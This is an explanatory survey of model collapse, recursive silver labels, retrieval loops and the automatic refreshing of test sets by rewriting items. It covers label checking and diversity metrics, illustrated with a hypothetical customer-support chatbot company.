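Instead of adding real data, a developer can check the model's output and keep only what passes. Yi and colleagues showed that this can stop the decline but carries over the verifier's bias. According to *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), the dataset can grow more slowly from one generation to the next without collapse if every round of filtering shrinks the estimation error. The proposed filter learns to do this from human labels, so the quality of those labels limits how well it works.

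Qiao and colleagues studied a verifier that covers only part of the range it should. Their example is a hospital that cannot pool records with other hospitals and so checks synthetic data against its own patients. In the mathematical version, the verifier is a filter that keeps the fraction α of samples closest to a preferred target. They proved that the mean then moves to that target and the variance falls to zero, even when all earlier data stay in the pool, which prevents collapse when there is no filter.

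This can happen quickly. If a Gaussian's mean is already at the target and the filter keeps the nearest quarter of each generation's samples, the kept samples have only 3.3% of the variance of the Gaussian that produced them. If each generation adds as many kept samples to the pool as there were originals, the pool's variance drops to about 10% of its starting value after ten rounds. By then the originals make up one eleventh of the pool and supply most of the remaining variety. The decline slows after the first rounds, with the variance falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

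The image experiments support this only in part, because the risk from a narrow filter depended on the data. Qiao and colleagues trained image generators for ten rounds, keeping one of every four candidate images. They divided the real images very unevenly among ten parties, so that each had a narrow reference set for its filter. One filter kept the candidates nearest to the centre of the reference images. Recall is the share of the real images' variety that the generated ones cover. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this filter lowered recall to 0.35, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On CelebA, a set of faces, it raised recall from 0.28 to 0.46. It also raised recall on a third set, STL-10, but worsened overall image quality there.

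Broader references helped in every case. When the parties combined their scores without sharing raw images, recall reached 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on the other two sets. The chatbot company could do the equivalent by having experts in billing, medication and account security contribute examples to the filter that new replies must pass. A filter built only from billing replies might reject a well-written question about drug interactions because it looks unusual.

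### When the labels move the target

The experiments so far pass whole texts, images or samples from one generation to the next. Zhang and Chen studied a loop closer to silver labelling, in which every generation gets fresh inputs and only the labels come from the previous model. They examined variable screening, where analysts score each variable by how strongly it is related to the label, keep the top few, and fit the final model to those alone.

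When the labels come from a previous model, the rule screens for variables related to that model's answers, rather than to the truth as it would with true labels. The target of the search changes as those answers change over the generations. Zhang and Chen call the resulting loss of relevant variables screening collapse.

Their main model is a linear one. Each labeller learns from r examples with p variables, where r is smaller than p, and then labels the next batch. With fewer examples than variables, a fit can recover only part of the pattern. If the variables are uncorrelated, each fit keeps on average a fraction r/p of every relevant variable's weight, so after g generations

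remaining weight = (r/p)ᵍ × original weight

With 80 examples per 100 variables, 41% of the weight is left after four generations and 17% after eight. The average scores stay in the right order, since those of the relevant variables all shrink at the same rate and those of the irrelevant ones stay at zero. But the random error in the scores does not shrink with the averages, so irrelevant variables increasingly outrank relevant ones by chance. In the noise-free version of the model, the selection eventually becomes no better than choosing at random. If three of 100 variables matter and the rule keeps 20, the chance that it keeps all three falls to 0.7%.

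Correlated variables worsen the problem because some of the weight can shift from relevant variables to irrelevant ones. This can reverse the order of the true scores, in which case a larger screening sample makes the rule more likely to choose wrongly.

The damage from bad labels remains after the labels are corrected. Zhang and Chen split the final model's prediction error into the loss from variables that screening left out and the error in fitting those it kept. Better labels can correct the fitting error, but refitting with only the selected variables cannot recover the loss from the missing ones, except to the extent that a retained variable is correlated with a missing one and can stand in for it.

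#### The gene-expression test

Zhang and Chen used a public dataset about riboflavin (vitamin B2) production, with 71 observations and the activity of 4,088 genes as variables. In each generation, a simple nonlinear model produced new labels. They then selected genes with three screening rules and made predictions from those genes with a standard regression method. They repeated the procedure over 100 random splits into training and test data, and always measured the final error on real labels.

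Over successive generations, the model-made labels agreed less with the real ones, and the genes selected by each of the three rules overlapped less with those selected from real labels. In one comparison, Zhang and Chen used the model-made labels to select genes but the real labels to fit the final model. Error still rose, so fitting with real labels did not undo the effect of selecting genes with model-made ones.

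A company that uses old labels to choose a judge's criteria can carry the old judge's omissions into the new one. Suppose an analyst searches past silver labels for features associated with "unacceptable" and writes the new judge's checklist from the results. If the old judge had stopped flagging drug interactions, the checklist would omit them. Even if experts later corrected thousands of labels, a judge restricted to that checklist would still miss drug interactions until someone rebuilt it from gold labels.

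#### Why both remedies fall short

One of the two remedies Zhang and Chen tried was to keep real labels for half of the observations. In the gene test, this generally preserved more of the right genes and reduced the error, but the gain varied with the screening rule. Keeping real labels does not enlarge the screening sample, so random error can still hide the gap that those labels preserve.

Accumulating all earlier batches worked better for two of the three rules. The third, which measures how much information a gene carries about the label, was less stable, although accumulation gave the lowest error for all three when the final model also trained on the recursive labels. In the linear model, accumulation stops the weights from shrinking repeatedly. With 80 examples per 100 variables, they stay near 80% on average instead of falling to 17%. But in the long run, the pooled labels reflect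 only what could be learned from the first batch of real data. If a relevant variable was ranked too low based on that batch, millions of further labels would repeat the mistake.

### A loop without training

Models can also lose variety with no change to their parameters. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has found. They asked what happens when some of those documents are articles that the same model wrote from its own earlier answers.

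They used 1,019 questions, some asking for named things ("What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?") and some more general. The starting documents were web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round a model answered the question ten times, and a further request turned one or more of the answers into online articles. The three designs differed in what happened next:

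- All the documents gave way to the new articles in every round.
- One new article replaced one original document per round.
- The new articles joined a growing pool, and a search chose which passages the model would read.

A simulation counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for general questions, when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse, up from 126 (8%) in the first round. In the search design, which is the most realistic, between 74% and 83% ended in collapse, depending on the model and type of question. Control runs without the model's own articles showed only ordinary random variation.

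When a single new article by the model replaced one original document, 23% of the questions about named things had collapsed by the next round, compared with 29% when all the documents were replaced at once. A copying effect alone would be roughly proportional to the number of articles, so the model must have given its own article extra weight. In the same round, it cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, human-written originals 7.4% and other AI-written originals 9.4%. Its own articles were generally better organised and more direct, but among documents with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3%.

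Which answers survived depended partly on chance. In repeated runs on the best Twitch streamers, different names survived each time. In a run on the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten first answers but in none of the final ones. Questions whose first answers named more distinct things were less likely to collapse, though the link was modest.

The simulations leave out new human writing, which would keep arriving on the real web, and Druck and Smith do not show that the process is already under way there. They also tested open questions, where varied answers are desirable. Correct labels in an answer key should be identical, so the result is more relevant to writing test items than to labelling them. If the chatbot company shows a model some existing replies and asks for new ones, examples from the same model may have an influence far out of proportion to their number. Examples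 from a different model might have less influence, since AI-written originals received hardly more citations than human ones, but Druck and Smith left the effect of one model's articles on another for later work.

### What carries over to a test set

When no model trains on an evaluation set, the central step of the classic loop is missing. The model that rewrites the company's replies has the same parameters after the eighth refresh as before the first, unless its provider updates it. It doesn't lose rare topics because last quarter's set omitted them, and there is no equivalent of the 1% loss of variance per generation. If replies become more alike, the cause is the model's existing tendencies, the examples in its prompt or the choice of seeds.

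Sampling error carries over only under some refresh policies. If the company rewrites every reply exactly once, no topic can disappear by chance. If it draws 5,000 seeds at random from the latest version, with repeats allowed, a topic with a single reply has a 37% chance of vanishing at the first refresh and an 81% chance of having vanished by the eighth. A topic with five replies has a 35% chance of vanishing within eight refreshes. Complete collapse is not a practical concern because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, the time it takes grows with the size of the dataset. For 5,000 replies spread over 20 topics, it would take thousands of refreshes, or more than a thousand years at one per quarter. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly forecast that large models will not fail catastrophically but will suffer a real loss of rare cases.

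Replacement does apply to test sets, since they retire old items on purpose, often because the items have leaked. Accumulation is harder to copy. The company can keep its original replies private and use them as seeds, which gives the steady error rate calculated earlier. Keeping every version and drawing seeds from the whole pool is a weaker safeguard. After eight refreshes, a new reply would be 2.7 rewrites away from an original on average, instead of the eight that result from using only the latest version. At the 3% reversal rate used earlier, inherited labels would agree with experts 92.4% of the time, compared with 80.5% for seeds from the latest version and 97% for seeds from the originals. Agreement would also keep falling slowly, without the limit that protects the linear model. That limit exists because random noise cancels out when a model fits many examples together, which doesn't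 happen to wrong labels in a test set.

Training a judge or a chatbot on the labels restores the missing parts of the loop. Researchers have trained models on benchmark labels, including those of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation. A judge trained this way learns from a finite sample, its errors shape the next sample, and rare rules can disappear from both. The results on mixing real and synthetic data apply much more directly here, and they support keeping all past gold labels in the training pool rather than only the latest few hundred. A weaker loop can arise without formal training if developers choose between chatbot versions by their score on the set. The judge then works like Qiao and colleagues' filter, and its blind spots influence which version developers keep and therefore which replies the company collects next.

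Nearly all the theory assumes that the truth is fixed, which isn't the case for a company that refreshes its test set because its policy or its customers have changed. A gold label from two years ago may reflect a rule that the company has since dropped. Training the judge on that label would move it back towards the old policy, just as training a model on sound original data moves it back towards the truth. Experts therefore have to recheck the gold labels affected by a policy change before the company accumulates them.

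## Producing new test items by rewriting old ones

Once the chatbot company has a private set of original replies with up-to-date gold labels, a model can turn them into new test items. The procedure has five steps: choose seeds, choose a kind of rewrite, generate the new items, remove duplicates, and check that the old label still holds. The last step is the hardest. Teams that checked their rewritten items usually found a wrong answer or another serious fault in 5% to 20% of them.

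### Choosing seeds and a kind of rewrite

The choice of seeds determines which topics the new version covers, and rewriting every original item once keeps the rare topics. Seeds also affect difficulty. In *Automating Dataset Updates Towards Reliable and Timely Evaluation of Large Language Models*, an early study of automatic refreshes, Ying, Cao and colleagues (2024) generated questions about sports stars and found that models scored higher when the star's Wikipedia page had more views. A refresh that happened to use more famous names would make every model look better.

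The kind of rewrite determines what happens to the label:

| Kind of rewrite | Example | Old label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | New wording, or a translation | Should still hold |
| Changed values | Two notebooks become four sketchbooks | Needs recalculating |
| Harder variant | "What does this reaction produce?" becomes a comparison with similar reactions | Rarely fits the new question |
| New item in the same style | Another statement about the same basketball player | The model writes a new one |

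*AutoEvoEval* (2025) lists many finer operations, such as condensing a question, adding irrelevant facts, or replacing the correct option with "None of the above". The last change follows a fixed rule, so the new answer is certain. When a language model rewrites the item, nobody knows in advance whether the answer will change.

Light rewrites are safer for labels but do little about leaked items, while the rewrites that protect best against leakage need the most label checking. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, 2025) tested 20 kinds of rewrite on ten models. They trained each model on the original items to imitate a leak, then measured the share of rewritten items where this training did not change whether the model answered correctly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, this share was 88.2% when the rewrite changed only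 the sentence structure, the same as with no rewrite. It was 91.2% for new items in the same style and 97.1% for new recall questions on the same subject.

### Generating items and removing duplicates

Researchers can have the model write the answer along with the new question, or leave the answer to a later step. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model to give a mathematics problem a new story and new numbers but keep the same reasoning, difficulty and type of answer. They forbid the model to solve the problem and use a separate process to find the answer. Ying and colleagues have the model write the whole item, including the answer. This is simpler, but the same model then produces both the question and its label.

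According to *SAGE* (2026), prompting strong models to write variants of test items is costly because few of the variants are usable and the checks on them are unreliable. *SAGE* instead proposes two small specialised models, one to write variants and one to grade them.

Removing duplicates is mostly automatic. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups questions whose lists are very similar, and keeps one from each group. Questions kept from larger groups count for more in the final score. This weighting could be a mistake for the company, because a model that writes the same billing question 40 times would give billing more weight than the experts intended.

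### Checking that the old label still holds

Suppose a customer has forgotten a password. The company's experts have labelled the seed reply acceptable, and a model produces two rewrites:

| | Reply | Inherited label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | "I've emailed a reset link to the address on your account." | acceptable | acceptable |
| Rewrite A | "Please check your registered phone for a code that lets you choose a new password." | acceptable | acceptable |
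| Rewrite B | "I've emailed a reset link to the address you just gave me." | acceptable | unacceptable |

Rewrite B would let anyone with an email address take over the account. It also shares far more words with the seed than rewrite A does, so a check for similar wording would score the mislabeled rewrite higher.

Published examples include a rewrite that kept the stored answer correct and one that didn't. In a seed problem from Zhou and colleagues, James pays $5 for two notebooks of 50 pages each, and the question asks for the price per page in cents. In the rewrite, a student pays $16 for four sketchbooks of 80 sheets each. Every number in the problem has changed, but the answer is still 5. Sun and colleagues describe a rewrite of "At what age can you vote?", a question with no single answer because the voting age varies between countries. The rewriting method added background about democratic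 participation that included the words "In the United States", which made the stored answer incorrect.

A good check hides the stored label at first. In *OKBench* (2025), which builds multiple-choice questions from news articles, annotators first guess the answer without the article, then answer from the article. They then see the stored answer and judge whether the article supports it. The company's experts could likewise label a rewritten reply before seeing the label it inherited. The checklist in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) has separate yes/no questions for whether a rewrite keeps the meaning and whether it keeps the answer. The sketchbook problem would pass the question about the answer but fail the one about meaning.

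Models can do some of this checking. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests models on questions that another model has rewritten in the styles of different people. Two models each check whether the rewritten text still supports the stored answer, and disagreements between them widen the error bars on the final score. The researchers also read the 60 items in each benchmark whose scores had changed most. This review can catch dramatic failures but will miss wrong labels that hardly change the score.

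### An early test on MMLU and BIG-Bench

Ying and colleagues tried two ways of refreshing a test, using five tasks from MMLU and five from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks for language models.

In the "mimicking" method, a model reads one item and writes a different one in the same style. For example, it turned "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" into "Jamal Murray made 10 three-pointers in a row", and both are labelled "plausible". The "extending" method reduces an item to its subject, such as the player's name or a law of physics, and the model writes new questions about it that test recall, application, analysis or evaluation. Programs filtered out bad mimicked items on three of the ten tasks, and on the other seven the model checked its own answers.

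Mimicking usually removed the advantage a model gained from training on leaked test questions. When Ying and colleagues trained the small model Llama-2-7b on the original international law questions, its score on them rose from 57.8% to 95.9%, but its score on the mimicked questions rose only from 70.0% to 70.8%. Mimicking did not remove the advantage on a task about computer algorithms, where training a larger Llama model on the originals raised its score on mimicked items from 3.4% to 43.3%. They suspect that the model had learned how often each answer from 1 to 10 occurs.

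Five computational linguists then rated 120 mimicked items. They gave full marks for fluency 94.7% of the time, but for answer accuracy only 86.7% of the time. For 60 extended items, the accuracy figure was 92.7%. With a sample of 120, the true accuracy rate for mimicked items could be from about 80% to 92%, and the raters agreed on accuracy only 82.8% of the time. At the 86.7% rate, about 665 labels in a set of 5,000 replies would be wrong or partly wrong, although Ying and colleagues consider these results evidence of high reliability.

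### Why stable scores do not show valid labels

Ying and colleagues tested stability by running the mimicking procedure four times and giving each version to 11 models. The standard deviation of a model's score across the four versions was between 0 and 3 percentage points. The procedure therefore gives similar results each time, but the labels could still be wrong at the same rate in every version.

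If a model truly answers a share a of the questions correctly, and a share v of the stored answers is wrong, its score is roughly

score = a × (1 − v)

This ignores the few cases where a wrong response happens to match a wrong stored answer. With a at 90% and v at 13.3%, the score is 78%. If all four versions have the same error rate, the model scores about 78% on each, so the standard deviation is close to zero. The score might not drop if the tested model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, because those mistakes are marked correct.

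All 11 models scored higher on the mimicked econometrics questions than on the originals, by 8 points on average. Their scores varied by at most 2.4 points across the four new versions, so comparing only those versions would not reveal the shift from the originals.

All four versions also started from the same originals rather than from one another, so the experiment can't show whether errors compound when each version builds on the last, as the formula for inherited labels predicts. The versions may even have had many items in common, because Ying and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. At that setting, a model tends to produce the same output from the same seed.

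#### The Periodic Elements task

The refresh made one task, Periodic Elements, harder. The original questions ask for the next element in the table, as in "What element contains one more proton than hydrogen?" The researchers included the periodic table in the task description to help the model write new questions, and the model used it to write harder ones, such as which element has two more protons than hydrogen. GPT-4's score fell from 79.9% to 15.7%, and ChatGPT's from 53.9% to 2.9%.

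Ying and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra reasoning step. That may be right, since a program had filtered the items, but the drop is very large for one more step along a table, and the human ratings are not broken down by task. Faulty answers could have contributed. The researchers refreshed this task only once, so the stability figures leave out the task that changed most. If the company had made such a change without noticing, its chart would have shown every chatbot getting worse in the same quarter.

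#### Comparing item by item

Average scores can match even when the individual results do not. If a model gets only the first two of five questions right on the old test and only the last two right on the new one, it scores 40% on both. Sun and colleagues therefore pair each rewritten item with its seed and measure fidelity, the share of pairs on which a model that has not seen the seeds is right both times or wrong both times.

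Fidelity for Ying and colleagues' mimicking method averaged 0.763 on a set of school science questions and 0.696 on MMLU. The new content does not account for all of the mismatch, since just shuffling the answer options, which should not change the correct answer, lowered fidelity on MMLU to 0.814. Low fidelity does not prove that a label is wrong, because the new question may just be harder, but the company can use it to decide which rewrites an expert should look at first. This requires no labels beyond those already stored.

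### Hand checks since 2025

Zhou and colleagues retested Ying and colleagues' method on GSM8K, the school mathematics collection, and on MATH, which runs from basic high-school exercises to olympiad problems. They compared it with two other methods and their own:

| Method | Correct answers, GSM8K | Correct answers, MATH | Seeds that gave an item, GSM8K | Seeds that gave an item, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
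| Mimicking | 87.1% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewording, same calculation | 89.1% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| New numbers, answer from a program | 95.1% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| New problem, answer from a checked proof | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 59.2% |

Rewording is supposed to leave the calculation unchanged, yet about one answer in nine was wrong on GSM8K and nearly one in five on MATH. This matters most to anyone who lets rewritten items inherit the original labels. Some of the errors may come from the original sets, since GSM8K contains known mistakes. For both mimicking and rewording, accuracy on MATH fell from around 90% on the easiest two levels to between 75% and 80% on the hardest two, so a spot check of easy items would overstate the accuracy of the whole set.

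Human auditors then reviewed 2,400 of the rewritten problems, 600 per method, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with those verdicts on every item and every criterion. Perfect agreement is believable for arithmetic but surprising for judgements of ambiguity. The published rates are also not quite consistent. On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues report 80.7% correct answers for mimicking on the problems that their own method could rewrite. Those problems make up 88.3% of the total, so the overall figure could be at most 83% even if every other answer were correct, but the reported figure is 87.1%. The ranking of the methods is probably sound, but the exact percentages are less certain.

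#### What a strict check removes

Zhou and colleagues translate each new problem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model judges three times whether the translation matches the English, and they keep the item only if all three judgements are positive. A second model searches for a proof, Lean checks it, and the stored answer must appear word for word in the proof. Lean's check guarantees the answer to the formal problem, but a language model still judges whether that problem matches the English one.

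Because the method is strict, it discards more hard items than easy ones. It kept 92.2% of candidates at the easiest level of MATH but only 33.7% at the hardest, and none of 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. A set that began with equal numbers at all five levels would end up with 28% of its items at the easiest level and 10% at the hardest. Zhou and colleagues avoided this imbalance by drawing more candidates until each level had about 200 items. A stronger prover than their 8-billion-parameter model would also keep more of the hard problems.

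A strict judge would have a similar effect when the question is whether a chatbot's reply breaks company policy, which no prover can settle. If the company keeps only rewrites on which several judges agree, most of the discarded replies will be borderline, and the new version of the test set will be easier for both chatbots and filters.

#### Valid questions and correct rankings

Shashidhar and colleagues use models to write new questions from documents rather than rewriting old items. Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 of these questions, and each question received three ratings. They checked whether the question was clear, made sense and could be answered from the source document. About 85% of the questions were valid, but the rate depended heavily on the model that wrote them, reaching 96% for OpenAI's o3 mini.

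The same team recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each and tested eight models on the results. The new questions were harder, but the models ranked in the same order as on the originals. The validity check used other documents, so the share of faulty questions in the recreated subjects is unknown. The matching ranking is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because if one item in seven has a wrong answer, every model loses points, and models that are far apart will usually keep their order. But the company wants to know what share of its chatbot's replies are unacceptable, and faulty labels distort that figure directly.

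### Rewriting the rewrites

All of these checks cover items rewritten only once. Experiments in which each output becomes the next input, with no model retrained, show what can happen when each new version is rewritten from the previous one.

#### Texts move towards typical values

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. At each step the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models, ran every combination of text, task and model five times, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

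For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final value = I + s × starting value

If s is 1 and I is 0, texts keep their original values. If s is 0, all texts end up at the same value. If s is between 0 and 1, repeated chains pull texts towards I ÷ (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor, and the pull is stronger when s is closer to 0. Suppose I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attractor is then 0.5. After one chain, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58.

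They found this pull for every property, task and model. It was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero. It was also stronger for open-ended tasks. Continuing a text changed it more than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing changed it least. Results from a single step could be misleading, since the difficulty of a text hardly changed after one step but changed dramatically over many.

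This fits the earlier assumption that rewriting makes unacceptable replies acceptable more often than it makes acceptable ones unacceptable. But Perez and colleagues measured toxicity as rude or disrespectful language, so their results provide little evidence about replies that are polite but give dangerous advice.

#### Translation changes the facts

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated short English documents into another language and back up to 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined after stone slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 50 rounds, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and after 100, the money went to a small car. A label such as "the driver was at fault" would have become wrong, although every version reads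 like a news report.

Translation chains through French, German or Dutch lost few facts, while those through Thai lost the most. When each round passed through at least two languages and used a mix of models, the original text still supported only 5% to 8% of the facts after ten rounds.

In tests on 30 documents with one model, a low temperature and a stricter prompt both slowed the distortion. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Perez and colleagues likewise found a stronger pull at higher temperatures when the task was rephrasing. Telling the model not to add, omit or change any detail also preserved more facts. For the company, a low temperature protects the label but makes the new replies more alike.

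#### Programs return to the same structures

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to make 300 successive changes to a small program that steers a simulated agent around a grid. After each change, they recorded both the exact program and its structure, meaning the arrangement of conditions and loops without details such as "left" or "right". They accepted every valid change, so nothing rewarded the model for staying near a good solution.

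The experiment used 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains repeated an earlier structure. The median chain had about 10 structures. Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, produced about 143 from the same starting programs. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

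The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since several prompts asked for small changes and classical mutation can replace most of a program at once. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 structures per chain, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced 140. The effect of wording was hard to predict, because other prompts with similar meanings gave very different results. Results also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 225, though the researchers ran each model only once per prompt.

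#### How far this applies to test items

The three chain experiments show that meaning, tone and structure can change in a consistent direction, which makes wrong labels more likely. None of them measured whether test labels stayed correct, so they give no error rate that the company could use. Their chains are also much longer than any real series of refreshes, since 300 steps would take 75 years at one refresh per quarter.

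Real refreshes also include checks. Comparing each rewrite with the original item, rather than with last quarter's version, should catch a change such as a fine becoming compensation. The programming-problem chains described earlier included such a check at every step, and few of the accepted rewrites were unfaithful. The translation results probably overstate the danger for items that stay in one language, and Mohamed and colleagues used only small models. But they also tested plain rephrasing, with an instruction to keep the full meaning, and factual accuracy still declined over 100 rounds.

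The results on programs are the most relevant to variety. A support reply also has a structure, such as an apology followed by an instruction and an offer of further help, and a model can change the product and the customer's problem while repeating that structure. Starting from the originals each time prevents a long chain of rewrites, but it doesn't guarantee variety, because the same model with the same prompt may rewrite a reply similarly every quarter. A simple remedy is Zhou and colleagues' prompt, which can include an earlier rewrite and tells the model to produce something significantly different.

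Gurkan and colleagues recommend running a trial chain of rewrites before settling on a prompt. The company could rewrite 50 replies ten times in a row, count how many distinct patterns appear, and have experts label the first, fifth and tenth versions without seeing the seeds. These 150 expert labels would let the company estimate how often a rewrite reverses a label and whether reversals become more common with each step.

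## Checking that the new items remain diverse

A refreshed test set can be worse than the old one even if every reply is labelled correctly, because the replies may repeat a few patterns or a topic may have disappeared. Diversity scores can detect repetition, though each detects a different kind. They are poor at detecting the loss of a small topic, which the company can find more easily by counting the replies on each topic.

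### Four measures

The simplest measure, distinct-n, concerns wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) ÷ (total number of n-grams)

A score of 1 means that no run of n words (an n-gram) occurs twice. Common phrases recur more often in a larger set, which lowers its score, so comparisons need samples of equal length. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives an adjusted score, which divides the number of different n-grams by the average number that N random draws from V possible n-grams would produce, V(1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)ᴺ).

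A compression program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated passages with short references, which gives a second measure:

compression ratio = (original size) ÷ (compressed size)

A high ratio means a lot of repetition, including long stock phrases. Gzip only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, so the company should shuffle its replies before compressing them. Both measures treat a paraphrase as new text.

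Measures of meaning start from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Mean pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs of items:

mean similarity = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different items a set effectively contains. They go into a table K with n rows and n columns, where each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, so they can serve as the shares of n independent patterns. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

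Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose a set has four replies that form two identical pairs, and the pairs have nothing in common. Then K is

```
1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
```

The eigenvalues of K ÷ 4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi score is 2, which matches the number of different replies. The mean similarity is 0.33, because two of the six pairs match. If three replies were identical and the fourth differed, the Vendi score would be 1.75 and the mean similarity 0.5.

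Real embeddings rarely give a similarity of 0 to texts written for the same purpose. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared model answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as likening time to a river and to a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. If 0.7 replaces the zeros above, the two identical pairs have a Vendi score of 1.53, and four replies that all differ score only 2.18.

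Published scores are close to these values. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, report an average Vendi score of 2.01 for sets of four model-written sentences that each had to use the same few words. When they replaced two of the four with paraphrases of the other two, the average fell to 1.60. The company therefore cannot read a Vendi score as a literal count of different replies, but it can compare the scores of two versions if the sample size and embedding model stay the same.

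### Changes that the scores miss

Swapping names in a template is enough to raise a word-level diversity score. Four copies of "We have refunded your kettle order today" contain 24 two-word sequences, but only six different ones, so distinct-2 is 0.25. If the other three copies mention a lamp, a chair and a radio, distinct-2 doubles to 0.5, although all four replies still have the same structure. Many of the programs that Gurkan and colleagues studied also shared a structure.

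Having a model choose the replacement names may not even raise the diversity score. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) worked with requests that an AI agent must turn into commands for other software. They had a model propose four alternative values for details such as a city or a currency, and picked one at random. This slightly raised the variety of values in one public dataset and lowered it in another. Paraphrasing the requests had a similarly small effect. Models tend to choose the best-known values, and in one of the datasets most of the currencies were US dollars.

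Losing a small topic also barely changes the average similarity. Suppose 100 of the company's 5,000 replies (2%) are about drug interactions, and the mean similarity is 0.60 between two replies on other topics, 0.40 between a drug-interaction reply and any other, and 0.80 between two drug-interaction replies. The mean for the whole set is 0.592. If the refresh loses all 100 drug-interaction replies, the mean rises to 0.600, a change that a new batch of billing replies could easily cause.

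The Vendi score does a little better. Suppose the set has 20 topics with nothing in common, and the replies within each topic are identical. The smallest topic holds 2% of the replies, and the other 19 share the rest equally. Losing the smallest topic lowers the score from 19.8 to 19.0. With real embeddings, overlap between topics would make the drop harder to notice.

### Counting categories

A coverage count avoids this problem. Experts list the categories the set should contain, and the company counts the replies in each. If the refresh picks seeds at random, the number of drug-interaction replies should vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10. A count below 70 would almost certainly not be due to chance.

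*AILuminate* provides a published list of this kind. It introduces a test of whether AI systems resist prompts that try to obtain dangerous or illegal content, and sets out 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice. Specialised advice covers elections, finance, health and law, so every health prompt could disappear without the category's total falling. A team that cares about medication therefore needs to count medication prompts separately.

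Coverage counts have two other weaknesses. They count a hundred copies of one reply as a hundred replies, which is a reason to calculate a similarity score within each category. They also miss anything the experts did not think to list. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for unlisted groups. A language model reads random samples, writes its own criteria for sorting them, and then groups ten texts at a time, with a second check to remove unreasonable groups. Chen and colleagues repeat this 5,000 times and turn the results into a diversity score. The groups would be more useful to the company than the score, because experts could compare them with their list. A topic that makes up 2% of the set would appear in only 18% of the ten-text batches, so the company would need many batches to find it reliably.

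### Comparing with human writing

A diversity score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *MetaSynth*, Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues (2025) scored two sets of model-written financial documents alongside human-written text of similar length. One set came from a fixed prompt template that included real examples and told the model to avoid repeating its earlier documents. For the other, a coordinating model wrote new prompts for a team of specialised agents and asked for a rewrite when a document was too similar to previous ones.

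| Text | Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | Distance to nearest neighbour (higher is more varied) | Rare-word score (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, fixed template | 3.67 | 0.090 | 8.56 |
| Model, coordinated agents | 3.15 | 0.138 | 8.92 |
| Financial web pages | 2.74 | 0.236 | 8.13 |
| Wikipedia | 2.61 | 0.242 | 8.31 |

The agents closed just over half of the gap between the template and the web pages in compression ratio, but only about a third of the gap in distance between neighbouring documents. Both kinds of model text scored higher than the human text on rare words, so a team that tracked only that score would conclude that its model wrote with more variety than people do.

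Human authorship does not guarantee variety either. Greenstein and colleagues found that their generated requests were more varied than an established benchmark that researchers had written by hand. For the chatbot company, a sensible reference would be replies to a random sample of recent customer questions, because customers supply the range of topics and situations.

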